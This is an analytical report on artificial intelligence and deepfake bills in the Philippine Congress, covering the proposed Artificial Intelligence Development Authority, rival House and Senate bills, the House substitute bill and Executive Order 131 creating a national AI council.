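# Artificial intelligence bills in the Philippine Congress and the proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Authority

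## House Bill 7396 and the proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Authority

The Philippines has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI), though members of its Congress have filed dozens of bills since March 2023 that would place duties on the people who build and use AI systems. The earliest, House Bill (HB) 7396, would have created an agency called the Artificial Intelligence Development Authority (AIDA) to both promote and regulate the technology. Congress never passed it, but later bills also propose an AIDA, with different powers and under a different department. Meanwhile, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed Executive Order 131 in November 2026, which sets up an inter-agency council on AI, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026).

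### How a Philippine bill becomes law

A member of either chamber of Congress, the House of Representatives or the Senate, can file a bill. At first reading, the chamber hears the title and refers the bill to a committee, which may call agencies and outside groups to a hearing. When several bills cover the same subject, the committee can set up a technical working group to merge them, with advice from agencies and experts, into a substitute bill that replaces the originals. Rep. Javier Miguel Benitez, who heads the House working group on AI, has consolidated 26 bills, three resolutions and a privilege speech into one substitute bill, according to The Manila Times (2026).

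The full chamber debates and amends the text at second reading and votes on the final version at third. The other chamber then holds its own three readings, and the two must agree on the same wording before the bill goes to the President. The bill becomes law if the President signs it or does nothing for thirty days, but the President can also veto it. The statute that created the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT) took this route. According to the closing note of the Congress of the Philippines' *Department of Information and Communications Technology Act of 2015* (2016), the House passed its version in October 2015, the Senate adopted that version as an amendment to its own bill in December, and President Benigno Aquino III signed the result in May 2016. The floor stages can go quickly once a committee has finished. A Senate of the Philippines record shows that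 one House measure passed second reading on 22 November 2023, passed third reading a week later, and reached the Senate on 6 December.

HB 7396 lapsed when the 19th Congress, which sat from mid-2022 to mid-2025, ended. Each Congress lasts three years, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. To revive it, a legislator has to file it again in the next Congress under a new number, and the committee work starts over.

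### The bill and its refiling

Robert Ace Barbers, then the representative for the second district of Surigao del Norte, filed HB 7396 on 1 March 2023. In the bill's explanatory note, quoted by Cruz in *Bill seeks development, regulation of AI technology*, Barbers argued that AI could raise productivity and improve public services, but that its quick advance also carried risks the country had to address. By July he was calling for a government body to act as a "guardrail", and pointing to the rush to draft AI rules in the United States, Britain, the European Union and parts of Southeast Asia. The House had referred his bill to its Committee on Science and Technology, according to Andrade (2023), in *Lawmaker seeks to regulate use of AI technologies*.

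On 30 June 2025 Bernadette Barbers, the new representative for the same district, refiled the proposal as HB 73. The section numbers and clauses discussed below come from that text, the Philippine House of Representatives' *An Act Promoting the Development and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For the 2023 original, this section relies on accounts by reporters and policy trackers. The two bills look very similar. The sentences that Cruz quoted from the 2023 explanatory note recur in HB 73 with small changes ("rapid phase" has become "rapid pace"). Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Artificial Intelligence Development and Regulation Act of the Philippines*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, classes HB 7396 as a licensing measure with a registration requirement, and HB 73 also requires registration.

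One possible difference is who would assess the risks of AI technologies. Cruz and *Philippine AI Bill Proposes Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article on the Inquirer's technology site, both described AIDA as the body that would do so. The explanatory note of HB 73 assigns risk assessment to the organisations that develop or deploy AI. The reporters may have paraphrased loosely. The operative clauses of HB 73 do not assign the duty to anyone; section 7 only directs AIDA to write a national strategy that includes requirements for impact assessments.

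### What AIDA would be and do

Section 4 defines AI as the capacity of a machine or program to imitate human intelligence, for example by solving problems, learning or reasoning. It defines an AI system as any computer system or application that uses AI techniques to perform a task or make a decision. Neither definition sets a threshold for size, computing power or risk, so "AI system" covers both spam filters and systems that screen loan applicants.

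AIDA would sit under the administrative supervision of the Office of the President. A Board of Trustees would govern it and meet weekly, or as often as necessary. The board has five permanent members:

- the executive director of the Information and Communications Technology Office of the Department of Science and Technology (DOST), as chair;
- the head of DICT's industry development bureau, as vice-chair;
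- the head of the National Computer Center;
- one expert from the private sector;
- one expert from academia.

The heads of seven other bodies, or their deputies, would join the board ex officio. Four of the seven do police, prosecution, military or intelligence work: the justice department's cybercrime office, the national police's anti-cybercrime group, the armed forces' cyber command and the National Intelligence Coordinating Agency. The others are the National Privacy Commission, the telecommunications regulator and the securities regulator. The board could add other offices as needed. The President would appoint an executive director and two deputies, on the board's recommendation, to run the secretariat that carries out the law. The executive director would need at least seven years' experience in information technology. The bill has no rule for who picks the private-sector and academic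 members.

Two of the five permanent seats belong to offices that no longer exist. Section 15 of Republic Act 10844, the law that created DICT, abolished the Information and Communications Technology Office and the National Computer Center and moved their functions and staff to the new department. It was enacted in 2016, nine years before Bernadette Barbers filed HB 73. The error matters because the chair is one of the missing members and a quorum requires a majority of the permanent members. If the two seats stayed empty and still counted, all three remaining permanent members would have to attend every meeting. If DICT claimed the seats as the legal successor, it would hold three of the five, and DOST, whose only seat was the chair, would have none. A committee could fix this with a one-line amendment, but someone would first have to decide which department leads, which turned out to be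 contested.

Under section 7, AIDA would write the national AI strategy, conduct research, advise developers and users, and set legal and ethical standards for AI. It would investigate and penalise violations of those standards, license and certify developers and deployers, set security standards for AI systems, and take complaints. It would also report to the public, except where national security is at stake. Section 8 would have AIDA promote AI through research funding, incentives for responsible developers, partnerships between universities and companies, and training, so the same body would both fund and regulate AI projects.

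### Who would have to register

A programmer working alone in Surigao City might build a customer-service chatbot for local resorts that sends each guest's question to a language model run by an American company and shows the guest the reply. Would this programmer need to register with the Artificial Intelligence Development Authority (AIDA)?

On the wording of House Bill 7396, someone who builds a chatbot for resorts would have to register as an AI developer, even if someone else trained the model. The chatbot is an AI system because it is a software application that uses natural language processing to perform a task. The bill defines an AI developer as "any person, entity, or organization" that develops AI technologies, and it counts design, testing and deployment as development. Section 7(e) requires "AI developers and deployers" to register and to comply with AIDA's rules, with no exception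 for small firms, students, researchers or harmless uses. The resorts may have to register as well, since the bill leaves "deployer" undefined.

The American company also fits the definition of a developer, arguably better than the programmer does. But the bill has no clause on companies abroad and does not require them to appoint a local representative, so in practice the burden would fall on the person Philippine officials can find. AIDA might soften this in its implementing rules, but it probably could not lawfully exempt people the statute requires to register. It would be safer to put the exemption in the bill. The House's 2026 substitute is narrower and registers only AI systems, according to *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* (2026), a report from UP CIDS, a policy research centre at the University of the Philippines.

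### What AIDA could enforce

If the programmer does not register, Section 7(e) makes this a violation subject to "applicable administrative penalties and sanctions", but the bill sets none. The same clause refers to the rules of "the Council", a body that the bill never creates. Section 11 punishes violations with the penalties in existing laws and regulations. No existing law punishes failure to register with AIDA, which does not yet exist, and Philippine courts cannot impose a criminal penalty that no law has fixed. AIDA could write to the programmer and open an investigation, but it is unclear what else it could do.

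The ethical standards have the same gap. Section 11 covers breaches of "the AI ethics principles and guidelines", but the operative text does not list them. The explanatory note names transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy, but the definitions explain only transparency. AIDA would have to write the list itself and would have no penalty of its own for breaches. The penalty clause does apply to conduct that is already illegal, such as hacking or the misuse of personal data under the Data Privacy Act, but other agencies enforce those laws now. The bill also does not give AIDA the usual investigative powers to summon witnesses or demand documents, and it sets out no procedure for hearings or appeals.

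The bill is also weak on funding. Section 10 requires the government to allocate funds but specifies neither an amount nor a source. The DICT law, by contrast, funded the department's start with the budgets of the offices it absorbed and put later costs in the annual budget act. AIDA would absorb no existing offices, so its budget would depend entirely on what Congress gave it each year. Under the current draft, AIDA could publish a strategy, issue guidance and collect complaints if it had staff, but its licensing power would have little force without a schedule of penalties. These faults are ordinary in a first draft, and committees can correct them.

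### The hearing of May 2024

The House Committee on Information and Communications Technology heard HB 7396 on 6 May 2024. DICT, the Department of Justice and the departments of education, agriculture and local government were among the agencies that agreed with its provisions, according to ABS-CBN's *Govt agencies back creation of body to develop, regulate AI*. DICT undersecretary Jocelle Batapa-Sigue made the economic case, with a forecast that AI would add up to $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. DOST was more guarded and asked the committee to align HB 7396 and the other AI bills with existing statutes, including the Data Privacy Act, the Cybercrime Prevention Act and the consumer protection law. This request was important because section 11 relies heavily on existing laws.

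Dominic Ligot, founder of Data Ethics PH, declined to take a side on whether the country needed a new agency. He wanted quick action because people were already committing crimes with AI and the police lacked the means to respond. He also suggested a code of conduct. The committee members agreed to form a technical working group to harmonise all the AI bills.

### A new agency or a stronger DICT

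The one clear objection to AIDA at the hearing came from the Alliance of Tech Innovators for the Nation (ATIN), an industry group. Its lead convenor, Monchito Ibrahim, started by claiming that DICT is already the right agency to write the rules for responsible AI. Republic Act 10844 supports this reasonably well, since it makes DICT the government's main policy and planning body for information technology and requires it to consider "emerging technologies", though it does not mention AI by name.

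Ibrahim then said that DICT has no regulatory power. He was right about private AI developers, since none of the department's listed functions lets it license or fine them. His claim was slightly too broad, though, because the department can make rules for communications infrastructure in areas without service and set standards for the government's own systems.

If both claims hold, the country already has a suitable agency, and Congress can give it the power it lacks by amending one law. This is attractive because, although either route needs an act of Congress, amending DICT's charter avoids a new board, a new secretariat and further disputes over jurisdiction. Ibrahim's last claim was that it was too early for a new agency. ABS-CBN's report gives no reason for this claim, and it does not follow from the others, since someone could accept that DICT lacks the power and still think it should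 go to another agency.

DICT Undersecretary David Almirol Jr. told the committee that the department would need more money for AI because it had dissolved its division for emerging technologies for lack of funds. DICT could therefore receive the power to license developers and have nobody to process the applications. The same shortage would threaten AIDA, which would draw on the same national budget under a clause that guarantees no specific amount. Almirol's statement is good evidence that AI regulation needs guaranteed funding, but rather weak evidence about which agency should do it. A separate agency might defend its budget better than a division inside a large department can, but that is a guess, and nobody at the hearing offered evidence for it.

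Government economists later took a position closer to ATIN's. In *Policy Note on Artificial Intelligence*, Uy, Libre and colleagues (2025) at the National Economic and Development Authority, the planning agency, found that overlapping mandates among DICT, DOST and the trade department already caused confusion. They recommended that the President name a lead agency by executive order, give other departments roles that suit their expertise, and let each sector develop its own rules, because uniform rules could stifle new uses of AI. They also wanted a dedicated body to monitor progress and align policies, a narrower role than that of a licensing authority. An executive order can be issued quickly, but it directs the executive branch, so requiring private developers to register would still need a statute.

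The *AI Regulation Act*, HB 252 (Mercado-Revilla, Revilla and Revilla, 2025), follows ATIN's preference on location by proposing an Artificial Intelligence Bureau inside DICT. Its long title is nearly the same as that of HB 73. Several of the bureau's functions match AIDA's, including the national strategy, the research programme and the protection of people affected by AI. The bureau would also make rules to prevent AI from displacing workers, and would have to give Congress a roadmap within a year. The annual budget act would fund it. However, HB 252 has no licensing or penalty clause, so it would move the work to DICT without giving the department much of the power that Ibrahim found missing.

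The House does not oppose new technology agencies in general. Republic Act 10844 placed cybersecurity functions in DICT, but in August 2026 the House approved a bill for a separate agency on third and final reading, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House approves bill creating National Cybersecurity Agency* (2026). Opinion on a new AI body is split. In a live poll at a May 2026 forum with 138 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society, 51% favoured a commission, UP CIDS reported. Asked where to attach it, 39% chose DICT, 35% DOST and 17% the Office of the President, where HB 7396 had put AIDA. The poll is a poor guide to national opinion because participants chose to attend, but they are roughly the people a working group consults.

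### Barbers' later appeals and an AIDA under DOST

Barbers kept pressing for his bill, calling in October 2024 for a national "super body". He argued that DOST, the University of the Philippines and the education department were each writing their own AI policies while no national agency regulated the technology systematically (Andrade, *Lawmaker seeks AI 'super regulator'*, 2024). This is the best argument for AIDA in his public statements, because it explains why existing agencies might not be enough. The planning agency's economists made a similar point about fragmentation a few months later but drew a different conclusion. In 2025, as he was leaving office, Barbers urged members of the 20th Congress to revive the bill. By then he was stressing security and wanted a "watchdog" against foreign propagandists, lobbyists, bandits and terrorists who might exploit AI (Inquirer Plus, *Barbers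 pushes for AI-regulating gov't agency*, 2025). HB 73 followed and has been pending since 29 July 2025.

Other members proposed an agency of the same name in a different part of the government. *Brian Poe introduces innovative AI governance bill* (2025), an Inquirer report, describes the Philippine Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Rep. Brian Poe introduced in early July 2025 and which would place an AIDA under DOST. This AIDA would also write the national strategy, make rules and ensure compliance, but the rules would depend on risk. The bill would ban uses such as social scoring and indiscriminate facial recognition, and would put strict duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in law enforcement. Customer-service chatbots would only have to meet transparency standards, and minimal-risk uses would face even fewer rules. The Surigao programmer would be much better off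 under this bill. Providers of general-purpose models, such as the American company in the example, would have to document their systems and disclose information about training data. The bill would also create a regulatory sandbox where developers could test new systems under supervision before releasing them more widely.

HB 9582 is similar. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as a risk-based framework with banned practices, stricter requirements for high-risk systems and an AIDA attached to DOST, and lists it among the bills that the House is merging into its substitute bill. An attached agency can still operate independently. For example, Republic Act 10844 attaches the National Privacy Commission to DICT for policy coordination, but the commission continues to operate under its own charter. An AIDA attached to DOST on those terms would still make its own decisions on licences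 and violations.

The published descriptions do not establish whether Poe's bill and HB 9582 are the same, because the Inquirer report gives no bill number and Morrison Foerster names no author. The numbering suggests that they are separate filings. The House numbers bills in order of filing, and HB 73 and HB 252 both date from 30 June 2025, so a bill filed within the following week is unlikely to have reached 9582. HB 9582 could be a later version of Poe's text or another member's bill based on the same model.

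## Comprehensive AI bills in the 20th Congress and why none has become law

Legislators filed many AI bills when the 20th Congress began. Some would create an AIDA, and others a council, a bureau or a commission. Two House bills from 30 June 2025 are detailed enough to show how a comprehensive law might work. Martin Romualdez, who was Speaker of the House until September 2025, filed HB 13 with Andrew Julian Romualdez and Jude Acidre. Raymond Adrian Salceda filed HB 57, which he calls a National Artificial Intelligence Code. Policy Observatory's *HB-00013* (2025) and *HB-00057* (2025) reproduce the two bills online.

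### The main bills

| | HB 13 | HB 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | M. Romualdez, A. J. Romualdez, Acidre | Salceda |
| Regulator | AI Board of six agency heads, with the DICT secretary as chair | Bureau of AI Systems under the DICT secretary's direct control |
| Risk classes | None | High-risk systems, which the bureau identifies from five factors |
| Main bans | Lethal autonomous weapons, harmful manipulation, social scoring, practices that undermine privacy | Social scoring, undisclosed deception, autonomous systems that no human can stop, manipulation of vulnerable people |
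| Penalties | Six months to six years in prison for banned uses; fines of no fixed amount | Fines of up to ₱2 million for hiding the use of AI and ₱5 million for unregistered high-risk systems; six months to six years in prison, a fine of up to ₱10 million, or both, for the worst uses |
| Status | Pending since 29 July 2025 | Pending since 29 July 2025 |

HB 13 would divide the work among three new bodies. A council of experts, including an ethicist, a psychologist and a citizens' representative, would write a governance framework and a code of ethics. A research centre would also make policy, and the AI Board would enforce the law. DICT would host or chair all three, but DOST would supply the council's secretariat, run its nominations and write the implementing rules. This looks like an attempt to give both departments a share of the work. The board would have to act unanimously, so a single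 member, such as the head of the intellectual property office, could block a fine against a bank.

Salceda's bureau would have a simpler structure, with a single director appointed by the DICT secretary. It could issue subpoenas and inspect companies. It would also run public computing facilities and datasets, so, like AIDA, it would both promote and regulate AI. Section 9 would make the bureau's interpretation of the law binding on everyone unless the Supreme Court reversed it. That clause could well be challenged as unconstitutional, because lower courts interpret statutes too. The penalties also have a gap, because section 20 bans AI that exploits children or the elderly, but section 32, which sets the prison terms, does not cover that offense.

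HB 57 and HB 13 each contain a bill of rights. HB 57 lists eight rights, including a "right to non-obsolescence" for workers whom AI displaces. HB 13 lists five: protection from unsafe systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, a right to know and a right to a remedy. HB 13 takes much of its wording from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022 as non-binding guidance, but often changes what companies "should" do to what they "shall" do. If the bill became law, someone would have to decide what phrases such as "where appropriate" require. HB 3195 and Villafuerte's HB 2827 also list five fundamental rights, according to *From principles to practice* (Ferrer and Tupaz, 2026).

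In the Senate, Pia Cayetano's SB 25 would create a National AI Commission attached to DOST. Estrada's SB 852 would create a Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence, which is also the name of the council of experts in HB 13. Four more House bills, including HB 3195, propose a council of that name, according to MEXC's *What is the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), a reposted news explainer.

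Several of these ideas are older than the 20th Congress. According to the explanatory note of HB 13, Keith Micah Tan and Juan Carlos Atayde filed the bill in the 19th Congress. An AI bill in the Philippine Senate's archive, probably also from the 19th Congress, cited both the state's constitutional duty to promote the adaptation of technology and its duty to give full protection to labour.

HB 13 grants separation pay of at least one month's pay for each year of service to workers who lose their jobs to AI. The Labor Code already gives private employees the same sum when labour-saving devices replace them. The bill adds coverage for public employees and a programme to help displaced workers find new jobs. Its explanatory note says the bill will stop employers from making decisions solely on AI outputs, but no operative clause does this. Section 19 only requires employers to have a policy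 on how they use AI.

### A rejected loan applicant

Suppose a market vendor in Iloilo applies for a small loan through an app. The lender's AI scores and rejects her application within seconds, and no employee sees it.

She currently has few AI-specific rights, although the Data Privacy Act covers her personal data. In July 2026 the central bank issued AI principles for the banks and other firms it supervises. Newsbytes.PH's *BSP issues voluntary AI rules for banks, financial firms* (2026) calls them voluntary in its headline but describes them as minimum supervisory expectations. The principles would not help her if the app belongs to a lending company, because the securities regulator licenses lending companies.

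Under HB 13, the lender would have to tell the vendor that it uses AI, explain the outcome in plain language and let her contest it before a person. It could not discriminate on grounds such as sex, religion, age or disability. Enforcing these rights would be harder. The prison terms apply only to banned uses, and the closest ban covers AI that causes "unnecessary, unjustifiable and indiscriminate" damage. One mistaken rejection could be unnecessary and unjustifiable, but it is hardly indiscriminate. The offender must also have acted wilfully or knowingly. The AI Board could fine the lender for a lesser breach, but the bill sets no amounts, and all six board members would have to agree.

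The board might also struggle to find out what happened. Its inspectors could examine the records of "AI companies and laboratories", a phrase the bill does not define and which may not cover a lender using someone else's model. They could not see trade secrets, and a lender will probably argue that its scoring formula is one. However, the board could appoint "automation auditors" to study how an algorithm behaves. An auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results without access to the formula.

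HB 57 directly covers the vendor's case. Section 24 requires financial institutions that use AI for credit scoring to tell clients they use it, audit the system for bias and give people a way to appeal to a human. Section 16 also lets her ask a "competent and authorized officer" to review the decision. The lender would risk the ₱2 million fine if it hid the AI, and the ₱5 million fine if it had not registered the model and the bureau classed it as high-risk, which is likely for finance. She could also sue for damages. However, the bill sets no deadline for the review and does not require the officer to consider any information the model did not use, so an employee could quickly confirm the rejection.

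The two bills define social scoring very differently. HB 57 defines it as ranking people on aggregated personal data or behaviour, typically to decide who gets services or benefits. This nearly describes an ordinary credit score, and "generalized" social scoring carries up to six years in prison. Section 24 is written as if credit scoring is legal, so a court would probably read the ban narrowly, but the committee could remove the doubt by adding a sentence. HB 13's definition is too narrow because it covers only rating a person's influence from followers, friends and posts on social networks. A company could rank people by their purchases or travel without breaching that ban.

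### The House substitute bill

The House is now working from a single text, the substitute bill that Benitez presented at a business summit on 30 June 2026. The bill would create a Philippine AI Commission under DICT in phases and give AI users a bill of rights, The Manila Times reported. It would also ban, among other things, AI-generated abuse imagery and the use of AI to manipulate votes. Benitez said the drafters had compared foreign frameworks without copying them and had written the bill to survive a constitutional challenge.

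The commission could not use its powers until it met defined readiness requirements. This condition responds to the shortage of funds that DICT described in 2024. A regulator without staff cannot review high-risk systems, so companies could wait months for an approval that the law requires. But the condition also makes regulation easy to delay, because Congress could keep the commission's powers from ever taking effect by underfunding it, without voting to repeal the law. The risk of delay depends largely on who certifies that the commission is ready and whether there is a deadline.

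The bill would fund computing access for researchers and encourage small businesses and schools to adopt AI, and more of its provisions promote AI than restrict it, according to *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026), a Philstar.com report. The last reported step in the House was the working group's second meeting on 13 July 2026, which about 60 people from government, industry, universities and civil society attended.

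At a committee session in March, the invited speakers broadly supported a right to explanation, several ways to seek redress and risk-based rules, according to UP CIDS. They left the proposed national commission for further discussion.

A live poll of 14 questions at the UP CIDS forum on 26 May showed a similar pattern. UP CIDS reported that 82% of respondents wanted a law that sets general principles and leaves detailed rules to agencies, and 86% wanted the law to define the minimum contents of an explanation. Prison as a penalty had 92% support, although this means little without knowing for which offences. On funding, 64% preferred a specific appropriation combined with money from the annual budget.

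Cities and provinces can pass their own AI rules, so a lender with customers in twenty cities could face twenty sets of rules. In the forum's poll, 47% favoured letting national law override all local ordinances and 47% favoured a hybrid. The substitute bill does not address this, which could leave courts to settle it.

A committee can use a poll like this to see which questions still divide the people who follow the bill, but not to settle them. DICT led DOST as the preferred home for the regulator by only five or six people, if everyone answered. UP CIDS also counted four risk classes as a point of convergence, though only 52% voted for them. It was not a neutral organiser, since it had recommended four classes to the House two months earlier.

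The Commission on Human Rights has called for one "mother bill" with independent oversight. The substitute would be that single bill, but the independence of its proposed commission is less certain because the commission would be under DICT, which runs digital systems for the government and might have to answer for their faults. The proposed commission's charter could protect its decisions, as the National Privacy Commission's does, but a bureau under the secretary's direct control, as in HB 57, would have no such protection.

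### Whether there is an AI economy to regulate

Ferrer (2026) raises a different objection in *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, arguing that legislators are trying to regulate an AI economy that the country does not have. The Philippines does have an outsourcing industry, with 1.57 million workers in 2023 and 7.4% of national output, and AI is taking over its workers' routine tasks. If that is the main danger, licensing developers will not help much and could discourage the few companies that might create new jobs.

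This is a good argument against bills like HB 7396, which would make a lone programmer register, but a weaker one against rules for the companies that use AI. The vendor in Iloilo loses her loan whether the scoring model comes from Manila or California. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) pointed out in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that AI already makes decisions about Filipinos in hiring, credit scoring and public services. Ferrer does not seem to reject all AI law, since two months later he and Tupaz wrote about how to make an AI bill of rights work in a "downstream" country.

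Benitez said at the June summit, though not in direct reply to Ferrer, that "we should not stifle innovation, but we regulate the risk". He also argued that a credible law would be an asset for Philippine business. Everyone in the debate could accept that slogan, so it does not settle much. The substitute bill's support for researchers and small firms is a better answer, if Congress funds it. It is still unclear how much this would help call-centre workers whose jobs disappear.

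### Why there is no law yet

The bills' lapse in June 2025 is the best-documented reason none became law, but it does not explain why more than two years was not enough time to pass one. The House committee took fourteen months to hear HB 7396 and then still had to merge it with the other AI bills, so the bills were already late before they lapsed.

The number of rival bills also caused delay. HB 13 and HB 57 became pending in July 2025, eleven months before the summit where Benitez presented the merged text. Some of the merging should have been easy, because at least three bills list five rights and six propose a council of the same name.

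The regulator was harder to agree on. The disagreement is well documented, from the May 2024 hearing on AIDA to the forum poll two years later, and it is reasonable to infer that it delayed the bill. A committee can settle a dispute over fines by choosing a figure in the middle, but it is harder to compromise on which department an agency should belong to. HB 13 attempts a compromise by creating three bodies and a board on which every member has a veto.

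Funding is a better explanation for the design of the substitute bill than for the lack of a law, because Congress can pass a bill before finding the money for it. HB 13, for instance, would leave all its funding to later annual budgets.

The low priority of AI bills may matter more. In August 2026, the House passed a bill that would create a cybersecurity agency and impose security requirements on government institutions and operators of critical information infrastructure, Newsbytes.PH reported. So the House can agree on a new technology regulator with power over private companies when it wants to. This does not prove that AI ranked lower, since the cybersecurity bill may have had fewer opponents. But media advocates did urge legislators to work on a comprehensive AI framework instead of a bill against online disinformation, according to Eco-Business' *Philippine anti-online disinformation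 bill feared to threaten freedom of speech*.

The late start in the 19th Congress and the work of merging so many bills are enough to explain the delay up to mid-2026. It is less clear why the House has reported no further step since July, but the most likely reasons are the dispute over the regulator and the bill's low priority. Even if the House passes the substitute, the Senate will also have to pass its own version and agree on the regulator.

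### Executive Order 131

President Marcos signed Executive Order 131 on 12 November 2026 without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. The order adopts a national AI governance framework and creates a National Artificial Intelligence Council. The House's research department had recommended an executive order and a coordinating council to serve until Congress passed a law, according to BusinessWorld's *Think tank urges PHL gov’t to issue EO on AI regulation*.

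The Executive Secretary, the President's most senior aide, chairs the council, which reports directly to the President. The secretary of the Department of Economy, Planning and Development is vice-chair. Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council* (2026) lists the framework's four areas: ethics and principles, standards and assurance (checks that systems meet the standards), a risk-based policy toolkit, and enabling resources. The council will coordinate, facilitate and supervise the framework and the government's other AI initiatives, according to Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026).

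The choice of chair avoids the contest between DICT and DOST, at least for now. The Executive Secretary can speak for the President when departments disagree, which neither a DICT nor a DOST secretary can do. In June 2025 the President told DOST to lead the work on AI policy, according to the Presidential Communications Office's *Malacañang pushes for responsible AI use, warns vs disinformation ahead of SONA*. But by September 2026 the planning department was finishing the framework and waiting for his approval. Its secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, said the President's suggestions would make the framework "more workable and flexible", according to the Inquirer report *AI governance framework coming*. Palace press officer Claire Castro said the President wanted a single direction for AI, along with safeguards to keep public trust (Docot, 2026, *Castro*).

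An executive order can carry out only powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the President. Without a new law, the council cannot create a crime or set a fine for private companies. It also cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and a later president could abolish it with another order.

The council can still influence companies through agencies that have their own powers. If it adopted a standard for automated lending, the central bank could write that standard into binding rules for banks, and the securities regulator could do the same for lending companies. The vendor in Iloilo might then get her human review without an AI law. This would not work for most other software, including the Surigao chatbot, because no regulator licenses the companies that make it.

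Because of the order, Congress also has to settle how the substitute bill's commission would relate to the President's council. The commission would be under DICT, while the council reports to the President and has a different chair. A statute would prevail over the order wherever they conflict, but the two bodies could coexist, with the council coordinating departments and the commission regulating companies. In that case, the bill would need to state whether the commission must follow the council's framework or can write its own.

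## Bills against deepfakes

MEXC's *How Congress is looking to regulate deepfakes* (2026), a reposted Rappler article, lists eleven House bills and two Senate bills on deepfakes filed in the 20th Congress. These are separate from the general AI bills that the House is merging. The House has also passed a broad bill against disinformation that would cover some deepfakes.

Congressional interest in deepfakes is older than the AI bills. In November 2019, during the 18th Congress, Senator Ralph Recto called for an inquiry in *Resolution Directing the Appropriate Senate Committee to Conduct an Inquiry*.

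### What the bills count as a deepfake

Policy Observatory's *An Act to Combat the Malicious Use of Deepfake Technology, Promote Transparency* (2025) reproduces HB 250, which has one of the clearest definitions of a deepfake. The bill defines it as media that realistically shows "a person's speech or conduct that they did not engage in" and was made largely by technical means. The definition includes cloned voices and ordinary photo editing as well as AI. It excludes cartoons, which are not realistic, and genuine clips with false captions, because the person really did what the clip shows. HB 10567, from 2024, was narrower and covered only media made with AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Deepfake Accountability and Transparency Act (Bill 10567)*.

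A law against deepfakes could punish making one, sharing it, failing to label it, or using it to commit another crime. Suppose a man clones a shop owner's voice, a friend posts the recording without saying it is fake, and a swindler plays it to her customers to ask for money. A ban on making deepfakes would apply to the man even if nobody else heard the recording. A labelling rule would allow the recording if listeners were told it was fake. Fraud law already covers the swindler, so a new law could only raise his sentence.

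### HB 9425 and its successor

Lani Mercado-Revilla, Bryan Revilla and Ramon Jolo Revilla III filed HB 9425 on 25 October 2023. The official record of *An Act Defining Deepfake and the Imposition of Penalties Therefor* (2023) shows the bill pending with the House Committee on Information and Communications Technology from 8 November, and it lapsed in June 2025. The sponsors conceded in their explanatory note that deepfakes are "not inherently illegal" and can be useful, according to Inquirer's *Heftier fines sought on use of deepfake technology in crimes*. They filed HB 250 on 30 June 2025 and repeated the concession word for word. HB 250 is therefore a good guide to what they want, although its clauses may differ from those of HB 9425.

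HB 250 requires a label on every deepfake: text on an image, a spoken statement at the start of a recording, and both on a video. But it punishes a missing label only if the deepfake is "harmful", meaning someone made or shared it with intent to deceive, defraud or harm. The penalty is 6 to 12 years in prison, a fine of ₱2 million to ₱5 million, or both. Removing a label carries the same penalty. Using deepfake technology to "defame, deceive, commit fraud, or incite violence" carries 12 to 20 years, a fine of ₱5 million to ₱10 million, or both.

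The two penalty levels overlap because anyone who shares an unlabelled deepfake to deceive people has also used the technology to deceive. A prosecutor could therefore nearly always ask for the higher penalty. A student who fools classmates with a fake announcement from the principal could face 12 to 20 years in prison, about the same range as for homicide under the Revised Penal Code. The bill also bans obtaining a person's consent through coercion or trickery, but the penalty clause omits that offence, apparently because of a typing error. HB 7903, a later bill with the same short title, seems to correct this, since MEXC lists coerced consent under that bill's higher penalty.

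HB 250 exempts labelled deepfakes made for satire, art, education or research. It also exempts any deepfake whose subject consented in writing, even without a label. That exemption makes sense for a film actor, but it would also let a candidate mislead voters with an unlabelled fake video of himself rescuing flood victims.

### The Senate bills

In the 19th Congress, the Senate measure closest to a deepfake bill was Estrada's *An Act Criminalizing the Creation and Dissemination of Fake News* (2022), which would have amended the cybercrime law to punish people who knowingly spread false news. It would have covered deepfakes only as one form of falsehood.

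The main Senate deepfake bills of the 20th Congress are based on a person's right to control their own likeness. Bam Aquino filed SB 758 in August 2025, and Robinhood Padilla filed SB 1714 in January 2026. Both would require a person's express consent before anyone makes, publishes or distributes a deepfake of them. *Regulating Risk*, Menon's review for the Philippine digital rights group Foundation for Media Alternatives, lists both bills as pending in the Committee on Science and Technology. MEXC reports that the deepfake bills generally exempt satire, news reporting, art and education if the material is labeled and not malicious.

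SB 758 would fine people who do not label AI-generated content and let victims claim compensation for emotional and reputational damage. Platforms would have to remove harmful material within 24 hours of a verified complaint. Menon found that SB 1714 keeps these protections, extends them to commercial exploitation, fraud and threats to democratic processes, and sets higher maximum fines for deepfakes made without consent.

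Francis Escudero, then Senate President, filed SB 782, the Physical Identity Protection Act, by early August 2025. Bombo Radyo reported that he cited politicians and businessmen whose faces had appeared in promotions for dubious investments. According to GMA News' *Senate bill eyes imprisonment, fines for malicious use of AI*, the bill would punish with prison and a fine of up to ₱1 million anyone who creates, reproduces or publishes a person's "physical attributes" without consent "in any media content". Read literally, those words cover a newspaper photograph of a senator taken without consent. Bombo Radyo describes the offence as covering only AI-generated content, which is surely what Escudero intended, but the definition of the offence should state that limit.

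### HB 3905: longer sentences and liable companies

Rep. Zia Alonto Adiong's HB 3905 would raise the penalty for an existing crime by one degree when the offender used AI, but it would not create a deepfake offence. Philippine criminal law arranges prison terms in steps called degrees. For example, one degree above a term of six months to six years is six to twelve years. Adiong filed the bill in August 2025, and it is pending in the House Committee on Information and Communications Technology.

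The penalty increase in HB 3905 may change little, because the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 already raises the penalty by one degree when someone commits an ordinary crime through information and communications technology. A swindler who sends a deepfake over the internet already faces that longer term, so HB 3905 would lengthen it further only if courts applied both increases.

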